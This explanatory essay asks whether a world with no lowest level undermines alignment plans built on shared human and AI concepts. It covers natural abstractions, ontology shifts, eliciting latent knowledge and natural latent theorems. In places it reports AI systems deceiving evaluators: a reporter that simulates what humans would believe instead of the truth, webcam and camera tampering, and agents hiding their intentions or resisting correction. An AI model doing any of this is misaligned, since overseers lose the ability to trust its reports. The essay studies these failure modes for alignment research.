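# Does a reality without a fundamental level undermine ontology identification and natural abstractions?

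## Why some alignment plans depend on shared concepts

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their designers intend. This is difficult partly because people state their aims using concepts like trees, homes, health and other people, while an AI system uses internal concepts that emerge from training and that no engineer chose. Several plans for aligning powerful AI rely on these two sets of concepts overlapping, so that researchers could find something close to the human concept of a person inside the system and build a goal around it.

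Some philosophers and scientists, for reasons unrelated to AI, doubt that nature has a lowest level, or that its laws and categories hold everywhere. If they are right, there might seem to be no objective set of concepts for people and machines to share. Whether that follows depends on what the alignment plans assume.

### The basic terms

The air in a bedroom contains something like 10²⁷ molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but someone deciding whether to turn on the heating uses only one number, the temperature.

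An *ontology* is the set of things, properties and relations that an agent (a person, an animal, an AI system) uses to model the world. The person by the thermostat has an ontology of rooms, radiators and temperatures, while a physicist's simulation of the same air might contain only molecules and their motions. An *abstraction* is a summary of a system that keeps some information about it and discards the rest. For example, temperature keeps the average energy of the molecules' motion and discards where each molecule is.

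Temperature is also a *latent variable*, a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that explains patterns among observations. For example, it explains why butter softens as the thermometer reading rises. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, writes in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) that human values are about latent variables such as trees, cars and other humans, not the quantum state of the world. So a goal worth giving to an AI will mostly refer to things its sensors don't measure directly.

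Entropy can measure how much a summary leaves open. The *entropy* of a quantity, in bits, is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to determine it. If a thermometer is equally likely to show any of sixteen whole degrees, its reading has an entropy of four bits, since each question halves the options. If it shows 20 degrees half the time, and 21 and 22 a quarter of the time each, the entropy is only 1.5 bits. (In general, entropy is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all possible values, where p is each value's probability.) Concepts can be compared by the entropy that remains once an agent knows something else. A person who has read the thermometer by the window needs almost no further bits to know what the one by the door shows. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) count one agent's concept as translatable into another's model if the second agent's concepts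 leave almost no entropy about it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a condition under which the first agent can guarantee this.

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and training adjusts the connections between them. Its *representation* of an input is the pattern of internal activity that encodes the input. For example, a network that controls a heating system may never output a temperature, but its internal activity may track the temperature so consistently that a researcher can work out the temperature from it.

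A machine may not share anyone's concepts, and good behaviour alone can't establish that it does. Two models can make exactly the same checkable predictions with completely different internals, a worry that Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Wentworth gave an extreme example in a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. A system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt everything on the way out, and perform perfectly even though its internal activity looks like pure noise.

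### Two claims under one name

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* combines two claims, one of which could be true without the other. The first is that the physical world abstracts well, meaning that for most systems, the information that matters far away in space or time fits into a summary with far fewer numbers than a full description of the system.

The bedroom air shows why someone might believe this. No observer knows the molecules' starting positions perfectly, and collisions amplify the error. Wentworth roughly estimates that each collision between billiard balls doubles it. At that rate, thirty collisions multiply an error about a billionfold, and an air molecule goes through thirty collisions in a few billionths of a second. If the room is sealed and insulated, the only information that remains useful is the total energy and the number of molecules, which the collisions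 conserve, and the volume of the room. *The Plan* (2025), the latest of Wentworth's yearly accounts of his research strategy, argues that a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all end up predicting the gas from the same few numbers, because which numbers remain useful depends on the gas and has little to do with the observer.

Gases are an easy case, though. Wentworth extends the point to science in general with the example of a sled on a hill. Billions of things could affect its speed, including the phase of the moon, yet controlling perhaps a dozen of them makes the speed repeatable. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* objected that the social sciences are a notable exception, and that human values look more like what those sciences study than like sleds. The objection seems reasonable, because the gas argument relies on chaos and conservation laws, and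 it isn't obvious what would play their role for a concept like fairness.

The other claim is that a wide variety of minds will learn and use approximately the same summaries. This doesn't follow from the claim that the world abstracts well, because a given mind might not use a good summary even if one exists, and different minds could use different good summaries. Wentworth also lists a separate empirical question, which is whether these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought. AI systems could in principle all share concepts that people lack.

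His favourite evidence is how fast babies learn words. If a picture is a string of a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures, and a rule for "apple" has to answer yes or no for each. A learner who started with every possible rule open would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures, because each label supplies at most one bit. Babies need only one or two, so nearly all the narrowing down must have happened before they heard the word. Natural abstractions would explain how.

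The argument shows that a learner needs strong prior expectations about which things deserve a word. It is weaker evidence that an AI would have the same expectations, because a baby and its parents have brains of nearly the same design. Critics in the 2021 discussion pointed out that concepts vary even among humans. One described traditional Polynesian navigators, who follow a voyage by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, which is implausible because it may not exist. Another commenter proposed separating a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique" one, because science shows that compact summaries are useful, but alignment gets much easier only if there is one natural set of them.

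Wentworth replied that he never expected every mind to use every abstraction. Islanders near the equator, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, meaning that none lies arbitrarily close to another. So if two people both have a concept of snow, there is no real ambiguity about whether they mean the same thing, even if one divides snow more finely than the other. If that's correct, an approximate pointer to a concept is enough to pick it out, which is most of what an alignment plan would need. This remains a conjecture, and in 2021 Wentworth wrote that researchers lacked even the tools to test the hypothesis. By the end of 2025 he and Lorell had theorems about which summaries translate, but *The Plan* still called it a wide-open question how trained networks represent such summaries.

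### What Wentworth thinks hangs on it

*Ontology identification* is the problem of finding what in an AI's model of the world corresponds to the things people care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, says in *Ontology identification* that a solution also has to keep the AI's goal about the same facts in the outside world when the AI replaces its model with a better one.

Wentworth's own strategy depends on solving this problem. In *The Plan* (2023), he wants first to understand abstraction well enough that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, works reliably. Researchers would then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and write it into the part of the system that searches for plans, and so "retarget the search". *Convergence of abstractions*, by a second research group, describes a similar plan, which is to obtain a system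 whose world model represents human values accurately enough and then build a simpler optimiser that points at that representation. The group calls this far from a sufficient plan for safe superintelligence, though possibly a key stage in one.

Neither approach needs a perfect match between human and machine concepts. Suppose the AI's version of a goal differs from the true goal by at most a small amount ε in every situation, and the AI picks the outcome that scores highest on its version. It may overrate that outcome by up to ε and underrate the truly best one by up to ε, so the loss is at most 2ε. The loss can be much larger if the match is good in familiar situations but poor elsewhere. In Wentworth's example, Soviet planners judged a nail factory by the number of nails it made, and got heaps of useless thumbtacks. The number of nails had been a decent stand-in for what the planners wanted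 until the factory started maximising it. This is why he repeatedly asks for translations that are "robust" as well as faithful.

John Wentworth explained the stakes by comparing his views with Yudkowsky's in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). He uses "delta" to mean a small difference in belief that accounts for most of the other differences between two people. His best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects powerful AIs to think in terms alien to humans, at least where it matters.

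Wentworth then considers a deliberately extreme version of this, in which people build superhuman agents that pursue goals, and no faithful translation of human concepts into those agents' ontologies exists, perhaps because it would be too long to fit in the system. People couldn't give such an agent human values. They also couldn't get it to follow instructions reliably, because it couldn't represent what the words mean. Nor could they make it corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction from its operators, unless corrigibility happened to be one of the rare concepts natural enough to translate. An agent that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own alien notion of "humans", and would replace the real ones with something that fit that notion but took fewer resources. Interpretability methods, however good, would find only weak correlations that fail in new situations.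 The agents would also be clever enough to see that their goals and ours must diverge, which would give them a reason to hide their intentions. Wentworth writes that a 99% probability of doom seems reasonable to him in that world.

He calls the total failure of translation an oversimplification. In the more realistic version, a translation exists but is so long in the AI's internal language that installing it would take very high precision.

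If natural abstraction basically works, most human concepts have a reasonably short and robust translation, and all of those options become possible again, though that falls well short of a solution. Wentworth puts perhaps a 10 to 20% chance on Yudkowsky being basically right on this point. That is a personal estimate about a hypothesis Wentworth has spent years developing, and it is best held loosely.

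Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but that he expects a larger mismatch between its concepts and ours when they involve action or the AI's own workings. He guessed that he and Wentworth disagree more about whether anyone can steer an AI built by machine learning in a chosen direction at all, even with an adequate translation of its concepts. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect ordinary training to achieve that either, and that he mostly places his hopes in other techniques. So both treat shared concepts as something an alignment plan would need, but not as enough for it to succeed.

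### What it would mean to have no lowest level

The temperature of the bedroom depends on molecules, which depend on atoms, which depend on electrons and nuclei. This chain might stop at a *fundamental level*, a lowest description of nature that depends on nothing further and on which everything else depends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fundamentality* (2018) distinguishes the claim that the entities at the bottom are independent from the claim that together they form a complete basis for the rest. Leuenberger (2023) notes that metaphysicians widely, though not uniformly, assume such a level exists.

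People who reject the picture of a world built up from a fixed base may be rejecting quite different things:

- Endless descent: below every level lies another. Schaffer (2003), in *Is There a Fundamental Level?*, finds the evidence neutral on this.
- No privileged level: no level has a prior claim to be where the causes are, a principle that *Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation* applies to living things.
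- Local laws: regularities hold only within special arrangements, as Cartwright (1999), in *The Dappled World*, argues.
- Stabilised kinds: the members of a category, such as a species, share properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together, and not because they share an essence.
- Changing laws: the laws of nature themselves evolve on cosmological scales, as *Temporal relationalism* (2018) proposes.

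A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Physics might have a most basic set of particles even if every useful law about bedrooms held only under certain conditions. For example, a bedroom has a single temperature only while its air is well mixed. If someone opens a window in January with the radiator running, one number no longer summarises the room, whether or not quarks have parts.

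The plans also differ. One could write an AI's goal directly in terms of the smallest constituents of matter, look for the goal among concepts the AI has already learned, or rely on the AI to understand the word "human" roughly as people do. Which of these plans need nature to have a lowest level, and which need only that good summaries exist at the scale where people live and that the AI settles on the same ones?

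## Keeping a goal fixed when the model of the world is replaced

Physicists have several times changed their account of what matter is made of, and an AI that does science might change it again. So if programmers write an AI's goal in terms of the smallest constituents of matter, the AI's next theory may not include them. An *ontology shift* is a change in an agent's model that replaces the terms used to state its goals or beliefs.

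### The diamond maximiser

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He picked diamond because it has a precise physical definition, as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. If nobody can specify this goal, there is little hope of specifying goals about homes or health.

*Ontology identification problem*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, distinguishes two difficulties. The programmers might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they might know exactly what diamonds are but not how to find them inside the AI's model.

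To illustrate the trouble with finding them, the page uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its sensory input. A program that predicts a webcam feed well may contain a detailed model of the room, but there is no general rule for extracting the number of diamonds from an arbitrary program. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds doesn't help, because it could take over the webcam and feed itself pictures.

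One fix is to allow only models in a format the programmers understand. Suppose they know chemistry but have never heard of nuclei. They restrict the AI to models in which the world consists of indivisible atoms, each with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. They can then measure diamond simply by counting the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

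Then the AI finds experimental evidence of nuclei. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons plus some electrons, and would keep counting carbon atoms as before. This AI can't, because none of the models it can consider contains protons. The simplest explanation left is that an enormous computer, itself built from indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and controlling the webcam. The AI would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. It isn't obvious what it would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make many diamonds. Arbital describes the agent, metaphorically, as caring only about fundamental carbon.

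Rewriting the format in terms of quantum fields would fix this particular failure. But physicists have worked with quantum fields for only about a century, and something else may lie underneath them. A goal written this way is safe only if the programmers know the fundamental level in advance.

The commonsense response is to attach the old goal to the new description. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends this response as a norm, where a *utility function* is a goal expressed as a rule that gives every possible state of the world a score. If X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y takes over X's value. Suppose someone values warmth in the world for its own sake, and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They haven't lost anything, since warm water still contains what they valued. This argument doesn't require particles to be fundamental, because the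 same default applies again if particles turn out to have parts.

The default doesn't settle every case, though. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and a goal written before the discovery of neutrons doesn't determine whether carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this to asking how much people should care about chimpanzees. Once someone redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition includes or excludes chimpanzees, whether or not its author thought about them. So carrying a goal over to a new theory can involve a new value judgement, and every further theory may involve more.

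A commenter on the page objected that the problem arises only because of the toy example. The commenter said everyone agrees that hard-coding a model of the world and labelling the diamonds in it is a dead end, and that whatever process first taught the AI what a programmer is could presumably teach it again under a new theory of physics. I think this is right about hard-coding, but it moves the difficulty to the learning process, which has to identify the thing itself rather than something else that fits the same training data.

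Trouble is more likely to come from an AI changing how it represents familiar things than from new physics. A realistic AI would think about wings when designing aeroplanes and about atoms when doing chemistry. According to the page, it would probably find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovered new particles. Ontology shifts would therefore happen even if everyone already knew the world's lowest level.

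### A procedure for carrying a goal across

Some years before the diamond example, de Blanc tried to turn the commonsense response into a calculation in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He considers agents whose models have a finite number of hidden states. When the agent takes an action x, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. It then produces an observation with probabilities that depend only on the new state. A model therefore consists of one transition matrix Tˣ for each action and one observation matrix A. The old and new models share the same possible actions and observations.

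The goal is a utility function U on the states of the old model, O₀. To carry it over to the new model, O₁, we find a map φ from new states to old ones and score each new state by the old state it maps to. The new utility function is then U∘φ. The map can be probabilistic, in which case a new state gets the average score of the old states it might correspond to.

To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ even though it needn't be a true inverse. A good pair of maps lets the agent use either model in place of the other. For example, the agent could predict an action's result in the new model by translating its state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. The answer should be nearly the same as the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

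He measures "nearly" with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* D(P‖Q), which is the average number of extra bits someone needs to record outcomes that follow P if they designed their code for Q. The maps should make this total as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(This follows his verbal description. The printed formula has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, so the matrix dimensions don't match.) Only the structure of the two models matters, not the names of the states or what they are made of.

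His worked example is a corridor that an agent believes has four squares. The agent can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A simple computer search, run ten times from random starting points, found a map from the new squares to the old ones. The map sends each end to the matching end, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It sends the middle square to the old second or third, with a probability of about one half each. The carried-over goal gives the right end a score of 1 and every other square 0, as one would hope.

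This is an easy case because the agent can see the goal. The observation terms alone nearly force the right end of one model to map to the right end of the other. If the goal had been to stand on the old second square, the same map would give the new second square a score of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, a compromise that nobody chose but that might be reasonable.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only finite models, takes too much computation for large ones, and cannot handle new sensors or motors. Still, it shows that a goal can be transferred between two models even if neither is fundamental.

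### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) restated the problem for trained neural networks in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge which predicted videos look good. Some sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to model the tampering somehow, but the video won't show it. The researchers want to train a "reporter", an addition to the network that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions like "Is the diamond still in the room?"

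To make this precise, they suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a *Bayes net*, a set of variables with probabilities linking them. The variables may differ. A person may have one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor may instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A trained reporter could then work in either of two ways:

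- The direct translator computes the person's variables from the predictor's. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and reports where it is.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

People can supply training answers only where they are confident of the truth. In those cases, what a person would believe matches what is true, so both reporters get the same score. The reporters give different answers when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the answer matters most. If the training answers contain human errors, the simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

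Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to break the tie and found a possible failure for each. Some proposals improve the people's answers, for example by having AI assistants do science for them. In the limit, people would adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best. In the worst case, that net has no variable for diamonds, so people could use it to predict the video but not to answer the question.

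Another proposal penalises complicated reporters. The simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the AI's model of the world differs more from the person's. If the person thinks in terms of solid objects and the AI in terms of fields, with molecules and atoms in between, the dictionary for "how many people are in the room" might be longer than the model of the human.

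They think a deep mismatch over physics is a useful illustration but not very likely. They worry far more about messy internal computations that don't correspond to any human concept, at any scale. Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

A later suggestion in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations with identical video, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must answer both the same way, so training could reward reporters that answer them differently. That would rule out a pure simulator, though a reporter might still respond to some hidden difference other than the missing diamond.

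Experiments have given fairly encouraging evidence that models contain the knowledge researchers are looking for. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes one in which Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors whenever a cue such as the name Bob appeared. Simple classifiers applied to the models' middle layers could often still recover the right answer. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.7% average accuracy with a more elaborate method. In these tests, though, the researchers already knew the right answers and could state them in ordinary human concepts. The problem is different and harder when the model has no variable for diamonds.

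The theory has become more discouraging. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one the AI's own model makes most probable. It proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable AI will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that uses only behaviour and doesn't favour one equally capable AI over another may still produce the simulator. For example, an engineer might label simple code perfectly but miss subtle bugs in other code. An AI trained on the labels for the simple code might learn to predict either which code is correct or which code the engineer would pass.

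The theorem establishes a risk, not a certainty, and it doesn't cover methods that look inside the network. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables, so the impossibility result holds even without an ontology mismatch. Perfectly shared concepts therefore wouldn't guarantee honest answers.

Other recent work tends to assume that a translation exists or to change the training. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a capable model for which each human feature is a weighted sum of the AI's features. If this held in general, the dictionary would be short. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under oversight of varying quality, in the hope that it will then behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. The impossibility result seems to apply here too if behaviour alone determines which model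 the training produces.

### If the replacements never end

De Blanc's corridor and ARC's vault each involve one translation. Suppose instead that an AI keeps finding deeper theories forever, and each time translates the latest version of its goal into the new theory.

As an illustration, suppose the goal scores every situation between 0 and 1, and translation number k can change any situation's score by at most eₖ. After n translations, a score can differ from the original by at most e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. If these bounds start at 0.1 and halve each time, their sum never exceeds 0.2. If every bound is 0.1, the sum grows without limit as translations are added.

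| Number of replacements | Chain, errors halve | Chain, error always 0.1 | Direct translation to the original, error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.194 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1998 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.2000 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The agent can lose up to twice the total error, so if the errors start at 0.1 and halve with each replacement, the loss stays below 0.4. If each error is 0.1, no guarantee remains after five replacements, because the possible loss covers the whole scale. These are worst cases, and in practice some of the errors might cancel.

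Whether errors add up this simply depends on how one measures them. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, prove that with a suitable distance, the total error of successive translations between causal models is at most the sum of the separate errors. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used, the total can exceed that sum. In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. Simplifying the model to ignore one of them gives an error of 0.22, and then ignoring the other gives a further error of 0.39. But the divergence between the first model and the last is 1.52, far more than the sum of 0.61. With both machines on their top setting, the first model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest point on the scale, and the last gives 0.01%. So an AI could check each new model against the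 one before, find every step acceptable, and still end up with a model very different from its first.

The errors might shrink with each new theory, because the theory still has to reproduce the everyday observations that the old one explained, and whatever lies beneath quarks probably matters less to diamonds than nuclei do. But a case like carbon-14 could turn up at any level, and changes in how the AI organises its concepts, without any new physics, have no obvious tendency to get smaller.

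The alternative is to keep the original goal and the model in which people stated it, and to map every new theory directly back to that model. De Blanc had something like this in mind for practical use: the programmer would write the goal in one understandable ontology, and the procedure would translate it into all the others before anyone turned the agent on. Even under the hundredth theory, the goal would then be subject to the error of only one translation instead of the accumulated error of a hundred. If every direct translation stays within 0.1, the goal also stays within 0.1.

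That condition may not hold, because a direct translation might get longer and harder to find as the AI's physics gets deeper. Christiano and colleagues remark that their example with more and more layers couldn't grow indefinitely, since the physical world has only finite complexity. Someone who thinks nature has no lowest level could reject that, but the dictionary translates only the AI's model, which is finite because it runs on a real computer. If the AI still represents diamonds as diamonds when it reasons about jewellery, the translation can be short however many levels lie below.

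Anchoring has its own problems. The original goal still doesn't determine what to do in cases that the people who wrote it had no concepts for, and an AI has to work out what "programmers" refers to in its new model before it can ask them. Agreement about observations isn't a sufficient anchor, because the human simulator's answers match people's judgments about every video.

Of these approaches, only a goal written in terms of the smallest constituents needs nature to have a fundamental level, and it also needs the programmers to know what that level is. A chain of translations can work without a fundamental level if its errors shrink fast enough. If they don't, a fundamental level wouldn't fix the chain, because the AI could keep reorganising its concepts after physics was finished. A goal anchored at the human scale, or a direct translator, needs the AI's model, at every stage, to contain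 something that a reasonably short and accurate translation can match to the diamonds or people in the original goal.

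## When two agents' concepts can be translated

Accurate predictions don't guarantee that an AI's model contains enough information to reconstruct a human concept. Suppose two thermometers hang in a bedroom, one by the window and one by the door. Alice thinks the room has a temperature, which both thermometers measure with small errors. Bob has no concept of the room's temperature and thinks the door thermometer copies the window thermometer with small errors. If Bob picks the right pattern of copying errors, he and Alice will give the same probability to every pair of readings, so no reading could show which of them is wrong.

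Wentworth and Lorell trace this problem, known as indeterminacy, to Quine. Alice can't control which concepts Bob uses, but she can choose her own, so Wentworth and Lorell work out which choices guarantee that Bob's concepts contain the information needed to reconstruct hers.

### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two thermometer readings, two batches of coin flips or two patches of a photograph. Each agent has a probabilistic model with a latent variable, Λ.

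A latent *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if, for someone who knows its value, neither part carries any further information about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

For example, the bias of a die mediates between its rolls. A run of sixes makes another six more likely to someone who doesn't know the bias, but not to someone who does.

A latent is *redundant* if either part alone is enough to work out its value, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

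Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

If the photograph shows part of a red bike in each patch, either patch gives away the colour.

Each condition is easy to meet without the other. A copy of the whole photograph mediates between its patches, but no single patch determines it. The number 7 is redundant, since anyone can write it down without looking at the photograph, but it doesn't mediate between the patches. A *natural latent* meets both conditions, as temperature approximately does for separate chunks of a gas in equilibrium.

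Real cases are nearly always approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell measure both failures in bits. The mediation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual distribution and one in which the parts are independent given Λ:

D( P(X₁, X₂, Λ) ‖ P(Λ) P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ) ) ≤ ε_med

This is the average number of bits that one part still reveals about the other to someone who knows Λ. The redundancy error is the entropy that remains in Λ after someone sees just one part:

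H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε_red

### Why Bob's concept determines Alice's

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redundant variable. Once the value of Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything computed from X₁ is independent of anything computed from X₂. But Λ′ can be computed from either, and the two results always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

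In the approximate version the errors add:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

To see where the terms come from, suppose someone who knows Λ then learns X₁. X₁ leaves at most ε_red bits of Λ′ unknown. It adds at most ε_med + ε_red bits about Λ′, because it adds at most ε_med bits about X₂, and X₂ leaves at most ε_red bits of Λ′ unknown.

Suppose Λ is a natural latent. Because it is redundant, every other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. It is also the largest redundant variable, because as a mediator it determines every other redundant variable. If two agents each have a natural latent over the same parts, each latent determines the other. The two latents are then isomorphic, meaning that they carry the same information even if the agents use different names or units.

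If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent mediates, Bob's determines Alice's, so he can translate her concept into his own terms. In the bedroom example, Bob's latent is the reading on the window thermometer. If Alice's concept is the temperature to the nearest degree, Bob can nearly always compute it from that reading, even though he doesn't believe that rooms have temperatures.

Natural latents are also the only latents with this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He can also use X₂, for the same reason. To be sure of a translation in both cases, Alice needs a latent that can be computed from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. The proof has to assume that Alice's latent mediates, as a reader of Wentworth and Lorell pointed out. Otherwise she could use a constant, which translates into every model but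 carries no information.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of entropy about the first batch's majority side.

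This figure is easy to check roughly. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The probability of that is about 0.06, and the doubt is then about one bit.

The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the majority side to within 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own majority with no error.

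The majority side is not a good natural latent, though, because it mediates poorly. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority side accounts for only about 0.9 of them. The bias accounts for all of them, but neither batch is enough to determine it exactly. Carol could round the bias, and coarser rounding would make both batches more likely to give the same value, but that value would account for less of the information they share.

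### When no natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ satisfy some deterministic constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and are independent given that shared value. Suppose a dealer chooses red or black, then deals each of two players a random card of that colour from a separate pack. The colour is an exact natural latent because each player can tell it from their own card and, given the colour, one player's card reveals nothing more about the other's.

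A little noise can destroy this. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of a fair bit X₁ and a copy X₂, where a fresh random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time. All four combinations of 0 and 1 are then possible, so X₁ = 0 can occur with either value of X₂. Any function of X₂ that always matches a function of X₁ must therefore have the same output for both values of X₂. This means the only exactly redundant variables are constants, which explain none of the correlation.

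| Chance of replacement | Bits that both parts determine with certainty | Bits the parts share statistically | Redundancy error if the latent is X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.955 | 0.045 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.714 | 0.286 |

With 1% noise there is no exact natural latent, but X₁ is still a very good approximate one. It mediates exactly, and only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it remain once X₂ is known. The theorem would therefore be of little practical use without its approximate version.

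*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates the limits of approximate natural latents for two correlated, normally distributed measurements. Unless the measurements are identical, a latent that explains all of their correlation contains some information that one measurement alone can't supply. The amount of missing information approaches half a bit as the correlation approaches 1. If some of the correlation may go unexplained, the larger of the two errors (the unexplained correlation and the missing information) can fall to about a fifth of a bit, but no lower.

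The same half bit appears with a die of unknown bias. If Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls, adding Bob's rolls to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate. This gives her half a bit of information about the bias, however many rolls she already has.

This isn't a serious problem when the measurements share a lot of information. Two people whose estimates of a room's temperature differ in the second decimal place still mean the same thing by temperature. The problem matters more when the measurements share little. At a correlation of 0.5, they share only about 0.21 bits, and a latent that explains all of it leaves about 0.29 bits that neither measurement supplies alone. A concept that people and an AI each infer from weak and different evidence might have this problem.

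### What the theorem assumes

Wentworth and Lorell assume the following about the two agents:

- Both use probabilistic models, and they give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about anything else.
- They divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, which is itself open to dispute.
- Alice's latent mediates according to her model, and Bob's latent mediates according to his. Neither has to match how the world really produces the observations.

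To get the guarantee, Alice's latent must also be redundant.

None of this requires a lowest level of nature. X₁ and X₂ can be thermometer readings, and Bob's latent can depend on something deeper, which depends on something deeper still, without end. Suppose an AI replaces its theory of physics a hundred times. If each theory makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has latents that mediate to within ε_med, then each theory's latents determine Alice's original concept to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits. This bound is the same for the hundredth theory as for the first, because each theory is translated directly into Alice's concept, not through the theories before it.

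But the theorem doesn't establish that the world contains natural latents for the things people care about. Wentworth and Lorell give informal arguments for a gas, a die, and any system in which some features last while the rest get scrambled. Nobody has done the same for health or fairness. Redundancy is especially hard to satisfy for a goal because, as a reader noted, people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining. For example, a perfect fake diamond in ARC's vault looks the same as the real one on every camera, so "the diamond is in the vault" isn't redundant across the camera feeds.

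A translation could also exist but be useless in practice. The theorem guarantees a function from Bob's latent to Alice's, but puts no limit on how long or difficult the function is. If Bob's latent is a raw photograph, the function must recognise the bike in it. If his latent is an encrypted photograph, as in Wentworth's extreme example, the function must decrypt it first. Both cases satisfy the theorem. An alignment plan has a much stronger requirement, because researchers must be able to find the translation and it must fit in the system.

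Wentworth and Lorell argue that real minds would tend to do better than this. A system with an internal information bottleneck benefits from representing the smallest mediator. A system that has to cope with missing or faulty inputs benefits from tracking the information that many inputs share. Natural latents fit both descriptions. The argument is plausible, but it is an intuition rather than a theorem, and only measurements can show how far it holds in trained networks. Wentworth and Lorell told a reader in 2025 that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models was probably very confused about it.

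### When the agents' predictions differ

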